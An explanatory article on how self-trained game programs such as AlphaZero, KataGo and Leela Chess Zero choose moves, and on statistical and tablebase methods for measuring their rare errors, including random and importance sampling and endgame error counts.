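# Finding the Errors of Self-Trained Game-Playing Programs

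## How self-trained programs choose moves, and what counts as a mistake

A self-trained game-playing program learns a board game by playing against itself, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules. The Google laboratory DeepMind made the method famous with AlphaZero, a single algorithm that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Two freely available programs, KataGo for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess, use the same approach. All of these programs beat almost any human player, but they still misplay some positions, and KataGo has lost to opponents that looked weak. Such errors are hard to find because the programs are stronger than the people who would check them and nobody can check every position. Testing the programs requires understanding how they choose a move and what makes a move wrong.

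### The self-play loop

At the centre of the program is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. It takes a position as input and gives two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability. The value estimates the result of the game from that position, on a scale from −1 (the player to move loses) to +1 (the player to move wins). The parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are noise. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero gets from there to strong play:

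1. At each turn of a game against itself, the program runs a tree search (in full, Monte Carlo tree search), which explores possible continuations guided by policy and value. Each pass down the tree is one visit. AlphaZero spent 800 visits on a move during training.
2. The program picks a move according to how many visits each move received. The same network plays both sides until the rules end the game.
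3. It stores every position from the game together with the share of visits each move received and the final outcome: −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the policy closer to the visit shares and the value closer to the outcome.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Training minimizes (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. In this formula, z is the outcome of the game, v is the value, π is the visit share of a move, p is the move's policy probability, and the sum runs over the moves.

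The loop improves play because the search looks ahead, which usually makes its visit shares a better guide to good moves than the policy alone. A network that learns to reproduce them gives the next search a better start. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, state that this requires the value estimates inside the search to be accurate enough. If these estimates are badly wrong for some kind of position, the search can favour the wrong moves, and the policy then learns them.

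*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo's main training run, which took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Wu, KataGo's creator, also gave the network extra outputs, including a prediction of who will own each point of the board at the end of the game. The ownership output provides information about which region the network misjudged, which a win or loss alone does not.

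### How the search picks a move

Each visit starts at the current position and works its way down the tree. At every position on the way it takes the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

- Q(a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move a, seen from the side of the player choosing.
- P(a) is the policy's probability for a.
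- N(a) is the number of visits a has received in this search, and N is the total over all moves in the position.
- c is a constant that sets how much exploring counts. KataGo uses 1.1.

The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits to a move accumulate. When a visit reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the new value to the average for every move along the path.

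Take an invented position with three legal moves after 100 visits, with c = 1.1:

| Move | Q | P | Visits | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.600 | 80 | 0.081 | 0.381 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.397 | 20 | 0.208 | 0.408 |
| C | 0 (untried) | 0.003 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The next visit goes to B, although A has the higher average. Suppose that visit ends in a position that the network values at −0.20. B's average drops to 0.181 and its score to 0.380, while A's score rises to 0.382, so the following visit goes to A. If the search stopped here, the program would play A, the most visited move, and the training target for the policy would be 79% for A, 21% for B and 0% for C.

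Suppose that C is the winning move. With the other averages unchanged, C would get its first visit only after about 8,700 total visits, more than ten times as many as AlphaZero makes per move in training. Meanwhile, training pushes C's probability from 0.003 towards zero. Both AlphaZero and KataGo counter this in training by mixing random noise into the policy at the position where the program has to move; KataGo's mixture is 75% policy and 25% noise. Wu found in informal tests that this was not always enough, because a good move that the noise brought up could get a poor first evaluation, and the search then dropped it. He therefore made KataGo give each move it tries at the top of the tree a minimum number of visits in training. Neither the noise nor the minimum applies deeper in the tree.

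### True results, mistakes and oracles

The true result of a position is the outcome when both sides play perfectly. In principle, one can find it by working backwards from finished games, whose results the rules define. The true result of any earlier position is the best result the player to move can reach with a legal move, assuming both sides play perfectly afterwards. A mistake is a move that makes the true result worse for the player who makes it, such as by turning a win into a draw.

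This definition is narrower than everyday usage. A move that wins slowly is not a mistake, and neither is any move in a lost position, because the result cannot get worse. The definition also doesn't depend on the opponent. A mistake that should lose the game still counts if the opponent misses the winning reply and loses. Mistakes or misjudgements that recur across positions with a shared feature form a systematic error.

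An oracle is a table or solver that gives the true result with certainty. Oracles exist for some small games and for some positions in large ones, and they show how far strong play can be from perfect play. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used AlphaZero's method to train a program on Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. They then checked 60 of its games against an exact solver. The program chose a move that the solver rated best on 1,700 of 2,165 turns (79%), and it chose a lower-rated move at least once in every game. The solver scores quick wins higher than slow ones, so some of those lower-rated moves may not be mistakes in the sense used here.

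### Go, and why nobody can check all of it

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and Black starts. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and takes its stones off the board.

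A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it against correct defence. Players usually make a group safe by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone placed in one has no liberties while the other stays open. A group that cannot escape capture is dead, even while its stones are on the board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring used in KataGo's training, each player gets a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White also gets komi, which is compensation for moving second. Komi is typically 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties. Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, a compact rule set popular with programmers, have no such step, so players have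 to capture dead stones before the game ends. KataGo trained on a version that relaxes this requirement inside territory that is safe beyond doubt.

The last rule bans repetition. Without it, two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, a situation called ko. The strict form of the rule, superko, bans any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which makes 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², arrangements. Some are illegal, because a group without liberties cannot stay on the board, but there are still far too many to check. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, cites an estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. If each atom could check a billion arrangements a second, checking them all would take about 10⁸³ seconds. The arrangement alone is also not always enough to determine the true result,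 because under superko the legal moves can depend on how the game reached the position.

### Winning without playing correctly

Match results can prove that AlphaZero makes mistakes at Go without identifying any of them, because perfect play from the empty board wins either for Black or for White. Silver and colleagues report a 100-game match in which AlphaZero played each colour 50 times and beat its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, by 60 games to 40. It lost 19 games as White and 21 as Black. If perfect play wins for White, AlphaZero made a mistake in each of the 19 games it lost as White; if it wins for Black, AlphaZero made one in each of the 21 it lost as Black. At least 19 of the 100 games therefore contain a mistake by AlphaZero. We can't make the same deduction from its chess games against Stockfish, then a champion program, because AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It may have made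 mistakes in some of them that Stockfish did not exploit.

Unpunished mistakes do more harm in training than in a match. Dean points out that an ideal value would measure the chance of winning against the strongest possible opponent, but nobody has data for that. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, fitted its value to the results of a policy playing itself, and its successors also learn from self-play results. Suppose a position is lost because of one hard-to-find reply, which the program's copy finds in one game out of fifty. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the losing side's average outcome is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A value of 0.96 matches the self-play average exactly, but the correct value is −1. Both sides tend to overlook the reply, so the games provide little evidence of the error.

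Other errors survive because training rarely reaches the positions where they would show. Trudeau and Bowling trace this to two features of AlphaZero's self-play. Every game begins from the starting position, and the program chooses its moves with some randomness only for the first few turns, after which it always plays the move its search visited most. Later positions therefore come mostly from lines the program already prefers. Trudeau and Bowling instead started many games from stored positions in the middle of play or in the search tree. In Connect Four and in Go on a 9 × 9 board, this version learned from fewer training steps and beat the standard one head to head. They measured wins rather than mistakes, but the gain suggests that the neglected positions matter. No choice of starting points could cover every position. KataGo's main run, for example, generated about 241 million training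 samples, while the board has 10¹⁷² possible arrangements.

### What a measure of strength measures

The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, a number calculated for each player from game results. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, which is 64% for a lead of 100 and 91% for a lead of 400. When KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, a Go program from Facebook, Wu calculated that KataGo led by 69 Elo points, give or take 36.

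A rating averages a program's results over the opponents and positions it happened to face. It also places all players on a single scale, which implies that a player who beats a strong opponent should beat a weaker one even more easily. An opponent that loses to amateurs but beats the program by reaching a kind of position it misjudges does not fit on that scale, and a rating computed from ordinary games does not reveal the weakness.

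In Go, players of unequal strength can even out a game with handicap stones, which Black places before White's first move. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two stones for a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. He resigned the first game, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026). He won the second by 4.5 points, which *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) called the first win by a professional over KataGo in an official game. He won the match by taking the third game by 11.5 points. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), could not calculate during his turns.

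This result is informative about strength, since professionals had fared badly against KataGo with the same handicap and few people expected Shin to win more than one game. It is much less informative about correctness. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) gave Black's lead at the start of the third game as 18.5 points, with a 99% chance of winning; 羊城晚报 put the worth of the two stones at about 17 points. These are estimates, but if they have the right winner, Black could have forced a win from the starting position. KataGo could then have lost all three games without making a mistake, while Shin must have made at least one in the game he lost. By the same estimates, KataGo recovered 12 to 14 points in the second game and 5 to 7 in the third, so it outplayed him even when it lost.

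The match also covered a narrow range of positions. Shin planned to avoid fighting and hold on to his lead, and he opened the second game with a long standard sequence that left KataGo less open board to catch up on. This was a sensible way to win with two extra stones, but it avoided the complicated fights in which misjudging a group would matter most.

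## What random sampling can show about rare errors

A match reaches only the positions that the two players steer towards. A tester can instead draw positions at random from a defined set, let the program move in each one, and count the failures. The arithmetic is the same whether a failure is a mistake according to an oracle, a lost game, or anything else the tester can recognise.

### A clean record

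Let p be the share of positions in the set on which the program fails. If a tester draws n positions independently, the program passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual bound is the value of p that gives a clean record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, a good approximation when p is small. If a program passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. After 3,000 such tests, the bound falls to about 0.1%. A program with a failure rate above the bound would pass every test less than one time in twenty.

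One chess endgame shows how loose this bound can be. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on positions in which each side has only a king and a pawn. With 400 visits a move, Leela made a mistake in 423 of 4,733,080 positions, a count they obtained by checking every move against a table of true results. Leela's exact failure rate on this set is therefore 0.0089%, or one position in about 11,200. A tester without the table, drawing positions at random, could expect the following:

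| Positions drawn | Expected errors | Chance of seeing none | Bound after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 91% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 33,500 | 3.0 | 5% | 0.009% |
| 100,000 | 8.9 | 0.01% | 0.003% |

A random sample of 1,000 positions would probably show no error, and the resulting upper bound on the error rate would be 34 times the actual rate. A tester would need about 33,500 positions for a 95% chance of finding even one error. If ten of the 423 errors shared a cause, the tester would need about 1.4 million positions for the same chance of finding one of those ten.

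The derivation also assumes independent draws. Positions from the same game resemble each other, so a thousand positions from ten games carry less information than a thousand from separate games. The 2,165 Connect Four turns that Kong and colleagues checked came from only 60 games.

### Records that contain failures

When k of n tests fail, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives a lower and an upper limit for the failure rate. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have that probability. For the upper limit, a computer solves

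Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, with i running from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The equation for the lower limit has the same terms, with i running from k to n. If there are no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because the interval reserves half of its 5% for errors in the other direction.

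The method uses the exact probability of each error count, so the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. The common shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, fails for rare events. When a test finds no errors, the shortcut gives an interval that contains only zero, which would mean the program never makes an error.

Suppose a tester draws 33,500 positions from the king-and-pawn endgame and finds three errors, the expected number. The confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.0018% to 0.026%, so its upper end is 14 times its lower end. When errors are rare, the relative precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many the tester has found. With a hundred errors, the tester could estimate the rate to within roughly 20% either way, but finding that many would take about 1.1 million draws, almost a quarter of the number of positions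 in the endgame.

### A failure rate belongs to a distribution

A distribution gives each position x a probability P(x) of being drawn. If c(x) is 1 when the program fails on x and 0 when it passes, the failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) × c(x), summed over all positions.

Changing P, the distribution from which positions are drawn, changes the error rate even if the program plays exactly as before. Leela's error rate of 0.0089% applies when every tested endgame position is equally likely to be drawn, but no actual series of games would reach those positions equally often.

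In self-play, a program mostly plays its preferred lines, which can hide its misjudgements. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a chess position that favoured Black but that a network evaluated as good for White. Ordinary tree search did not enter the position, so a tester who samples self-play games will rarely see positions like it.

KataGo's developers trained some networks with 5–10% of the data drawing on human games and other outside sources for starting positions or suggested moves. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, such positions can be very different from those that self-play produces from the empty board. The developers hoped the networks would handle more kinds of position, but warned that they might look slightly weaker in self-play matches.

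Random legal moves produce positions that hardly anyone would reach on purpose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used such moves to obtain chess positions unlikely to appear in published games. Kong and colleagues' Connect Four program matched the solver on 79% of turns in its own games, but on only 33 of 56 positions (59%) reached by random moves. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the second figure is 45% to 72%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Another of their programs played Chomp, a game of removing squares from a grid, perfectly from the starting position but not from random positions.

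Playing random moves does not sample legal positions evenly, because a game can reach some positions in many more ways than others. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, mentions a constructed set of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ candidates that includes every legal position. Drawing evenly from that set and discarding illegal candidates would give an even sample, but would take about 18 draws per legal position.

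Unfamiliar positions do not always make a program play much worse. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess network to imitate Stockfish, without self-play or search. They removed from its training data every position that only pawn promotion can produce, such as one with three white queens. The network chose Stockfish's top move on 56% of ordinary test positions, 30% of positions with extra pieces, and 2% of invented boards crowded with knights and rooks. On puzzles, however, unfamiliar combinations of pieces lowered the figure only from 71% to 68%. These figures understate how well the network plays when many moves are equally good, because a different winning move counts as a miss.

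KataGo and other Go programs that were superhuman in ordinary games missed many of the key moves in a constructed problem, number 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an experiment in which KataGo trained for a week with about 70% of its self-play games starting from the problem or its variations. Afterward, KataGo played most of the difficult lines well and suggested new moves.

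The largest differences come from an opponent that searches for the program's errors. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the 2022 KataGo network, which used 4,096 visits a move and a rule against passing too early. The Clopper-Pearson interval for KataGo's loss rate is 94.3% to 96.9%. Amateurs can nevertheless beat the adversarial program.

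KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from this kind of attack to its training, and a later network lost none of its 50 games against the opponent. By the 3/n rule, its loss rate was below 6%. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of 400 games against that network. Both results can be correct because the 6% bound applied only to games against the earlier version of the opponent.

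A bound on the failure rate carries over from one distribution of positions to another only if the two are similar. If no position is more than M times as likely in the second distribution as in the first, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of M. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound for the second distribution is 3% if M is 10, but there is no useful bound if M is 1,000. M can be enormous when a hostile opponent often reaches positions that almost never occur in ordinary play.

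### Guided sampling

Random sampling spends most of its tests on positions the program handles well. Importance sampling concentrates them where failures seem likely and then corrects for having done so:

1. Choose the distribution P whose failure rate matters.
2. Fit a model that predicts how likely the program is to fail on each position.
3. Use its predictions to build a second distribution, Q, that draws risky positions more often. Q is called the proposal.
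4. Draw n positions from Q and test the program on each.
5. Multiply each result by the importance weight P(x)/Q(x) and take the average.

The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × c(xᵢ)

If Q draws a position ten times as often as P would, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. The lower weight offsets the more frequent draws, so the estimate, averaged over many repetitions, equals the true rate. This holds only if Q can draw every failure that P can.

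Suppose a hypothetical model flags 1% of the positions in the king-and-pawn endgame as risky, and these include 400 of Leela's 423 errors. A tester draws 900 positions from the flagged group and 100 from the whole endgame. The expected number of errors in this sample is 7.6, compared with 0.09 in an ordinary sample of 1,000. Each error from the flagged group has a weight of about 0.011, and the estimated error rate is typically near 0.0085%, close to the true 0.0089%.

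The 23 errors outside the flagged group account for the difference. Only about one run in 2,000 would include any of them. Such an error has a weight of 10, so it would add a full percentage point to the estimate, making it more than 100 times too high. Estimates from the other runs would scatter around 0.0085%. Over many runs, the estimates would average out to the true rate.

### Learning where to look from weaker versions

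*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) addresses the difficulty in step 2, which is that a program that rarely fails provides few failures to learn from. The DeepMind team tested a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell. After about 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid typically failed once in 110,000 episodes. The team therefore fitted the failure model to data from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often.

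Finding one failure of the car took about 1,000 random episodes, or five when the model picked the starting conditions. Finding one failure of the humanoid took 110,000 random episodes, or 33 with the model. In the median case, the model cut the number of episodes by a factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid. A simpler method, which repeated the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, needed about 10,000 episodes on the humanoid and in one case found no failures.

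Estimating the failure rate is harder than finding a single failure, because the sample has to represent every kind of failure. To estimate the rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, guided sampling needed 750 episodes for the car, compared with 11,000 for random sampling. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure.

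A search for errors doesn't give a failure rate unless its results are weighted. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared Leela's evaluations of chess positions before and after rotating or reflecting the board. On a scale from −1 to +1, the evaluations differed by more than 0.5 for 0.05% of random positions. In searches that bred new positions to increase the difference, the share was 0.2% to 0.5%. This higher share measures how well the search worked. Converting it into a rate for ordinary positions would require knowing how much more often each position came up in the search than it ordinarily would.

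Uesato and colleagues' approach assumes that weaker versions of a program fail in ways related to the final one. Board-game programs have plenty of weaker versions. In the king-and-pawn endgame, an early Leela network made 41,763 mistakes with 400 visits, about a hundred times as many as the strong one. The strong network's errors may not resemble these, however, and evidence from Go supports caution. Wang and colleagues' opponent also beat a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, but did poorly against an even earlier one. A failure model fitted to the earlier network might have missed the weakness that the opponent exploited.

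### Later work and the limit of weighting

More recent studies have applied guided sampling to robots, control systems and language models, and much of this work deals with failures that the proposal rarely samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) repeatedly shifts its proposal towards the failures it has found, then mixes in draws from the original distribution, P. If a tenth of the draws come from P, no weight can exceed 10. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a similar mixture for a robot that fails about once in 2,800 runs. Random testing would need about 280,000 runs to collect 100 such failures.

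Other work improves the failure model or the statistics. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) combines several failure models and adjusts them as test results come in. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives error bounds for a finite number of weighted tests. The Clopper-Pearson interval does not cover weighted tests because it counts every failure equally.

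None of these methods can account for errors in positions that the proposal never draws. Suppose the tester in the endgame example takes all 1,000 positions from the flagged group, and the model is so poor that the group contains only 40 of the 423 errors. With more tests, the estimate would approach 0.00085%, about a tenth of the true rate, and appear more precise. Weighting could not correct this because the other 383 errors would never enter the sample.

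In practice, a very small probability is little better than zero. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the term under-coverage for a proposal that gives too little probability to failures that matter under P. Uesato and colleagues warn that an estimate from such a proposal will often be too low when the sample is limited. They suggest running plain random sampling alongside and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the computation. But if P describes ordinary games, draws added from P will almost never contain a position that only a hostile opponent would create.

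## Checking moves against solved endgames in chess and Go

Chess has oracles that give the true result of any endgame position with few pieces, and Go has a solver for some specially constructed endgames. When an oracle covers a whole set of positions, a tester can have the program choose a move in each one and count the moves that make the true result worse. The count has no sampling error, and every mistake in it is certain.

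### Building a tablebase backwards

A tablebase lists the true result of every position with a given set of pieces. A computer builds it from the end of the game:

1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, with each side to move.
2. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
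5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new marks appear. All remaining positions are draws.

Captures and promotions change the set of pieces, so the computer first needs the tables for the endgames they lead to. To solve king and pawn against king, for example, it needs the table for king and queen against king. Many tablebases also record the distance to mate, which is the number of plies (moves by one player) until mate if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible.

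Complete chess tablebases exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings. Lichess's *Op1* announced public tables for a large subset of practical eight-piece positions. The tables take up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes).

The same method can solve an entire game if the game is small enough. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) applied it to awari, an African game in which players move stones around twelve pits and capture them. They solved all 889 billion positions in 51 hours on 144 processors and found that perfect play leads to a draw. They then checked the eight games that two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, had played against each other at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Marvin chose a correct move only 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, although people had expected nearly perfect play. Marvin made 13 wrong moves in the last game and still won it. Romein and Bal counted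 a move as wrong if it gave up even one stone, so some of these moves may not have changed the result under perfect play.

### Leela in three- and four-piece endgames

Haque and colleagues tested Leela on nine endgames, three with three pieces and six with four. They left out four-piece endgames in which only one side could win or one side had only a king. They also dropped positions where every legal move gives the same result, because no mistake is possible there, and counted mirror images once. They tested all 20.7 million remaining positions.

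They compared two networks from the same training project. The strong one had a self-play Elo rating of 3,062 and was the best of its series up to May 2021. The weak one had a rating of 1,717 after 60 updates from a random start. It was also somewhat smaller, so training does not explain the whole difference. Each network played once with policy alone, choosing the move with the highest probability, and once with 400 visits. The table shows the number of mistakes. Each side has a king in addition to the pieces listed.

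| Endgame | Positions | Weak, policy | Weak, 400 visits | Strong, policy | Strong, 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against king alone | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against king alone | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook against king alone | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
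| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |
| All nine | 20,687,264 | 2,062,448 | 171,949 | 47,586 | 714 |

With policy alone, the weak network made a mistake in about 10% of positions and the strong one in 0.23%. Adding a search of 400 visits cut the weak network's mistakes by a factor of 12 and the strong network's by a factor of 67, even though the strong network had fewer mistakes to correct.

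The same pattern appears with larger searches. The strong network's mistakes fell from 714 with 400 visits to 249 with 800 and 89 with 1,600, so each doubling removed almost two thirds of them. Each doubling removed only about a third of the weak network's mistakes. With 1,600 visits, the weak network still made 79,991 mistakes, more than the strong network made without any search.

Haque and colleagues also published separate error percentages for won and drawn positions, but some of these are inconsistent with the counts of mistakes, so the counts are safer to use. For pawn against rook, the percentages imply that 400 visits doubled the error rate in won positions, even though the total number of mistakes fell from 13,227 to 196.

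The test also does not count a move as a mistake if it only delays a win. A program could therefore keep a winning position on every turn but never deliver mate, until the opponent claimed a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Testing moves one at a time cannot detect this problem, which Haque and colleagues left for future work.

### Errors at different decision depths

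Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by decision depth to find out which were hard. Decision depth is roughly how far ahead a player would have to calculate to prove which moves are good. In a won position, it is the distance to mate. In a drawn position where some moves lose, it is the longest distance to mate after a losing move. For example, a drawn position with three losing moves that allow mate in 15, 15 and 17 plies has a decision depth of 17.

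In all six four-piece endgames, the policy's error rate was highest at depths that contain few positions, including some very shallow ones. This is probably because the network saw few examples of such positions in training. However, Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase, not in the training games, and self-play does not reach all positions equally often.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives more direct evidence that missing examples cause endgame errors. An early design of its self-play program left the last part of very long games out of the main training data and searched those positions less deeply. The program then often failed to turn an advantage into a win before the length limit, which 27–32% of games reached at the worst stage. It used a shallow search's estimate in place of these games' missing results, and 36–38% of the training data inherited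 such an estimate. The unreliable estimates and the missing positions both made the network worse at finishing games, which left still more games unfinished. Putting properly searched endgame positions back into training closed the known gap in coverage.

Search changed where Leela's mistakes occurred. Haque, Husna and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that a 400-visit search removed all mistakes at decision depths below 35 in queen against rook. The number of mistakes at greater depths no longer tracked the number of positions. A few shallow mistakes survived in the queen against queen and pawn against queen endgames, but in general a short search could make up for a policy that had seen too few examples, as long as the proof of the right move was short.

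### When policy and search disagree

Haque and colleagues followed the search visit by visit in several positions to see how it corrects and creates mistakes. The policy influences the search less as a move gets more visits, so the values eventually determine which move the search chooses.

Search usually helps. In one position with a queen on each side, the policy assigned a probability of 10.7% to a queen move that only draws and 9.7% to one that wins. The estimated value was 0.35 after the winning move and 0.01 after the drawing move, and the search ranked the winning move higher after a few visits.

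Search can make the choice of move worse when the policy is right and the values are wrong. In another queen endgame, the policy slightly favoured the winning king move over a drawing move (7.3% to 7.0%), but the value was slightly higher after the drawing move (0.283 to 0.271). Leela chose the drawing move with 400 visits and the winning move with larger searches.

Leela took longer to solve a pawn ending. White could win by advancing a pawn two squares, and the policy slightly favoured this move over a drawing king move, by 35.6% to 34.8%. But the value was lower after the pawn move (0.105) than after the king move (0.146), and searches of up to 1,600 visits chose the king move. The pawn move wins because of a tactic 15 plies ahead. Both pawns become queens, and White's queen then checks the black king along the bottom row. When the king steps aside, White can capture the queen behind it.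 At about 2,200 visits, the search reached these positions, which have values above 0.99, and the pawn move's average value jumped. Leela chose the pawn move from 2,700 visits onwards.

In a pawn-against-rook position, both policy and value were wrong. White, in check from the rook and with a pawn one step from promotion, had two winning king moves and one tempting king move that only draws:

| King move to | True result | Policy | Value after the move |
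|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | Draw | 32.3% | 0.914 |
| d3 | Win | 28.4% | 0.850 |
| d5 | Win | 27.8% | 0.386 |

The correct value after the move to c3 would be 0, but c3's average stayed the highest for the first 6,000 visits. Leela switched to d3 only after about 12,000, because it plays the most visited move and d3 first had to catch up in visits. A tester who stopped at 1,600 visits would have seen the policy and searches of three sizes all choose the wrong move.

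Haque's master's thesis lists 19 four-piece positions in which the network's policy alone chose a correct move but searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 visits all chose wrong ones. These positions account for about a fifth of the 89 mistakes that the strong network still made with 1,600 visits. In these positions, the network's value estimates were misleading well beyond the first move, so the search kept collecting wrong estimates. More visits helped only once the search reached positions that the network evaluated correctly.

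### Five pieces, another program and newer networks

To see whether these results carry over to larger endgames, Haque also tested the strong network on queen and rook against queen. This endgame has about 122 million distinct legal positions. A random 1% sample contained 830,716 in which a mistake was possible. The sample is large enough that chance hardly affects the error rates:

| Search | Six four-piece endgames | Queen and rook against queen | Ratio |
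|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 0.23% | 1.86% | 8 |
| 400 visits | 0.0035% | 0.086% | 25 |
| 800 visits | 0.0012% | 0.052% | 43 |
| 1,600 visits | 0.00043% | 0.028% | 64 |

Search still removed most of the mistakes, but a smaller share than in the four-piece endgames, and the gap widened with every increase in visits. The extra piece may not be the only reason, since Haque chose this endgame partly because it contains difficult positions. Draws were harder than wins here. Policy alone failed in 5.2% of drawn positions, compared with 1.1% of won ones.

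In one position from this endgame, Leela chose a winning move with up to 36 visits, switched to drawing moves at 37, and did not return to a winning move until after 80,187 visits. But the first move was easy in the position with the longest win, 131 plies, where both policy and search chose a winning move from the start.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, compares Leela with Stockfish, which combines a small evaluation network with alpha-beta search, an exact method that skips lines that cannot affect the result. The study used tablebases with three, four and five pieces, and separated won positions from drawn ones. Without search, Stockfish made fewer mistakes in the three-piece endgames. Leela did better in 11 of the 14 four-piece groups, with about 87,000 mistakes in total against Stockfish's 147,000. In the five-piece endgames, where Black had a king and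 a pawn, Stockfish did better in 9 of 12 groups. With a search of 400 positions, both programs made far fewer mistakes on four of the harder groups, and Leela made fewer than Stockfish.

These totals are an imperfect comparison of the two designs. Sadmine and colleagues set both programs to an Elo rating of 2,850, the highest setting Stockfish offered. Stockfish's lower skill settings sometimes make it choose weaker moves, so this setting may have added mistakes. Leela was also weaker than in the earlier study. In rook against rook, it made 9,150 mistakes without search, compared with 252 for Haque and colleagues' strong network.

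Grouping mistakes by a feature of the position gave a more useful result. In the won positions of queen and rook against pawn, Stockfish made only 2,388 mistakes, but White was attacking the pawn in 87% of them, compared with 57.5% of the positions Stockfish played correctly. These shares imply an error rate of about 0.39% when the pawn was under attack and 0.08% otherwise. This systematic error is surprising because human players rarely miss the chance to take the last pawn. Leela made more mistakes in the same positions, about 1.1% overall, but its error rate was slightly lower when the pawn was under attack. Sadmine and colleagues did not test whether Stockfish still has this weakness when it searches ahead.

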